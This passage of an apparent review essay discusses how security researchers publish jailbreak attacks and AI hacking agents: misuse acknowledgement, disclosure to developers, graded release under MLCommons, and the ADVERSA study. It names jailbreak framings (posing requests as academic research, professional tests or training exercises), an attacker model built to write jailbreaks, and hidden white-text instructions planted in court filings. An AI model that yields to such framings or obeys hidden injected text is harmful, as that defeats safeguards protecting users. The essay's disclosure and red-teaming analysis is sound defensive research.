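| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 4 |
| Nothing about release | 23 |

Half of the papers therefore released something an attacker could use. The researchers acknowledged possible misuse of their work in 31 of the 54 papers (57%) but reported a concrete countermeasure in only eight (15%). Happe and Cito counted three kinds of countermeasure: restricting access, reporting a flaw to the company responsible, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. They did not count general advice, such as keeping software up to date.

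Researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged the risk of misuse more often (19 of 27 papers) than those who did not (12 of 27). Concrete countermeasures were equally rare in both groups, at four papers each. In the group that released nothing, the only countermeasure was the decision to withhold, so withholding was not part of a wider effort to help defenders.

Safety precautions were much more common during the experiments themselves. In 91% of the papers, the researchers described how they had kept the agent from doing damage, for example by running it on an isolated network, but these precautions don't prevent misuse once someone else downloads the agent.

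Nine papers described deliberately getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito treat this as a gap in reporting, since they coded only what the papers contained and some researchers may have told the developer without mentioning it. Their figures also don't show how often anyone misused the agents.

The figures also may not apply to jailbreak prompts. A hacking agent can become more dangerous without any change to its code when someone connects it to a better model, though only two of the 54 papers mentioned this. A fixed prompt, by contrast, is more likely to stop working as developers improve their models. In Fang and colleagues' tests, six of the 30 attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Programs that generate new attacks are more like hacking agents, because a better model could make them more effective too.

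Security conferences have started to demand more of researchers on ethics. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six major conferences, all of which can reject a paper on ethical grounds. Only USENIX Security firmly requires researchers to describe countermeasures or list the risks they have left unaddressed. Happe and Cito expect that researchers could satisfy most of the other rules by writing about possible harms without doing anything to reduce them.

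### Missing evidence of misuse and repair

Evidence that criminals use academic jailbreak code would make the case against release much stronger. None of the studies discussed here documents such a crime, but this is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because the researchers were not looking for it and criminals have no reason to reveal where they got their code. People do attack real AI systems, as the hidden instructions in Brazilian and American court filings show. But anyone with a word processor can hide white text on a white page, so these cases do not suggest that research code helped the attackers.

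These studies also don't document any case of a developer fixing a particular weakness because of a jailbreak paper. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their attacks before publishing *Jailbroken*, but that doesn't show that either company acted on the information.

In Fang and colleagues' tests, DeepInception succeeded on 42% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to GPT-5.1. This is consistent with OpenAI having trained its newer model against published attacks, but general improvements in safety training could have had the same effect. Publication doesn't guarantee a fix, since another attack, AIR, had been public for about a year when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and still succeeded 78% of the time. When they release a model, developers could provide some of the missing evidence by naming the papers they used in training and testing it.

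### Graded release

The MLCommons benchmark has the most detailed release rules of the studies discussed here. Maple and colleagues divide the material roughly as follows:

| Public | Restricted to authorised auditors and researchers |
|---|---|
| Broad categories of attack | The specific attacks used, their code and the altered prompts |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rates | The models, prompts and thresholds that make up the judge |
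| Overall results for each model | Individual prompts, answers and human labels |
| Results for each type of harm, averaged over all models | Results for each model on each type of harm |

They treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst realistic outcome instead of the most likely one. For each type of harm, they asked how severe and widespread the damage could be, whether anyone could undo it, whether the content had a lawful use, and whether a lack of information was holding attackers back. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all models.

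Doubts about accuracy, as well as danger, led researchers to hold results back. Experts in child protection said that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that deal with it. Maple and colleagues expect to publish those results in future, but only with margins of error, which their current judge is not accurate enough to support. They withheld the results for individual models on every other type of harm for the same reason.

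The answers to these questions would usually support more openness for the sector studies than for weapons. Most questions people ask about medicine, finance and law have lawful uses, and a lack of information is seldom the main obstacle to forging a sick note or slipping a misleading clause into a contract. The attack texts for medical chatbots are an exception, since they could contribute to a death and have no lawful use except testing. Controlled access would suit them, provided that hospitals and developers could get it, not only journal editors.

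A drawback of restricting access is that outsiders have to trust whoever grants it. MLCommons includes companies whose models a benchmark like this might test. So far, outside scrutiny of the attack code has included a review by one member organisation, which is better than none but less open than letting any critic examine the code.

### Telling the companies

Maple and colleagues used only known attacks, but their benchmark still has a policy of notifying the developers of the models it tests. A developer could block publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. The researchers also showed preliminary results to outside experts and working group members before publishing.

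*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) made the opposite choice and did not notify the three companies whose models it tested. The study used an attacking model to hold 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and four ended in a successful jailbreak. The successful attacks presented the request as academic research, a professional test or a training exercise. Owiredu-Ashley's reason for not notifying the companies was that these approaches were already well known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability.

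The study withheld the successful prompts but released its testing framework, including the attacking model. Owiredu-Ashley had trained that model because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Releasing the prompts and withholding the model would seem to limit misuse better, because each prompt covers one request while the model can write prompts for many others. One point in favour of the release is that the model was not very reliable. In early tests with longer conversations, it gradually strayed from its task and began thanking its target for the thoughtful replies.

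Researchers can reasonably argue against notifying companies about familiar techniques such as role-play and false professional claims. Companies have had years to read about these, and a separate notice for every paper could make them miss the few that describe something new. Researchers also have no reason to delay publication to keep a technique secret if it is already widely known.

But a known technique can still reveal something new about a product. Three of the four jailbreaks in *ADVERSA* succeeded with the first message, two of them against Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could know that academic framing sometimes works without knowing that its current model fully complied with a particular request. Doctronic's executives argued that Mindgard had found no new risk, but Mindgard's findings included a fault in Doctronic's own website. Happe and Cito want researchers to report every bypass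 of a model's safeguards and to give developers time to respond before new attacks become widely known.

Researchers should therefore tell the company whether or not the technique is new, but wait longer before publishing if it is. If the technique is already public, they can send the company the prompts and the model's answers on the day the paper comes out, which takes one email and doesn't help attackers.
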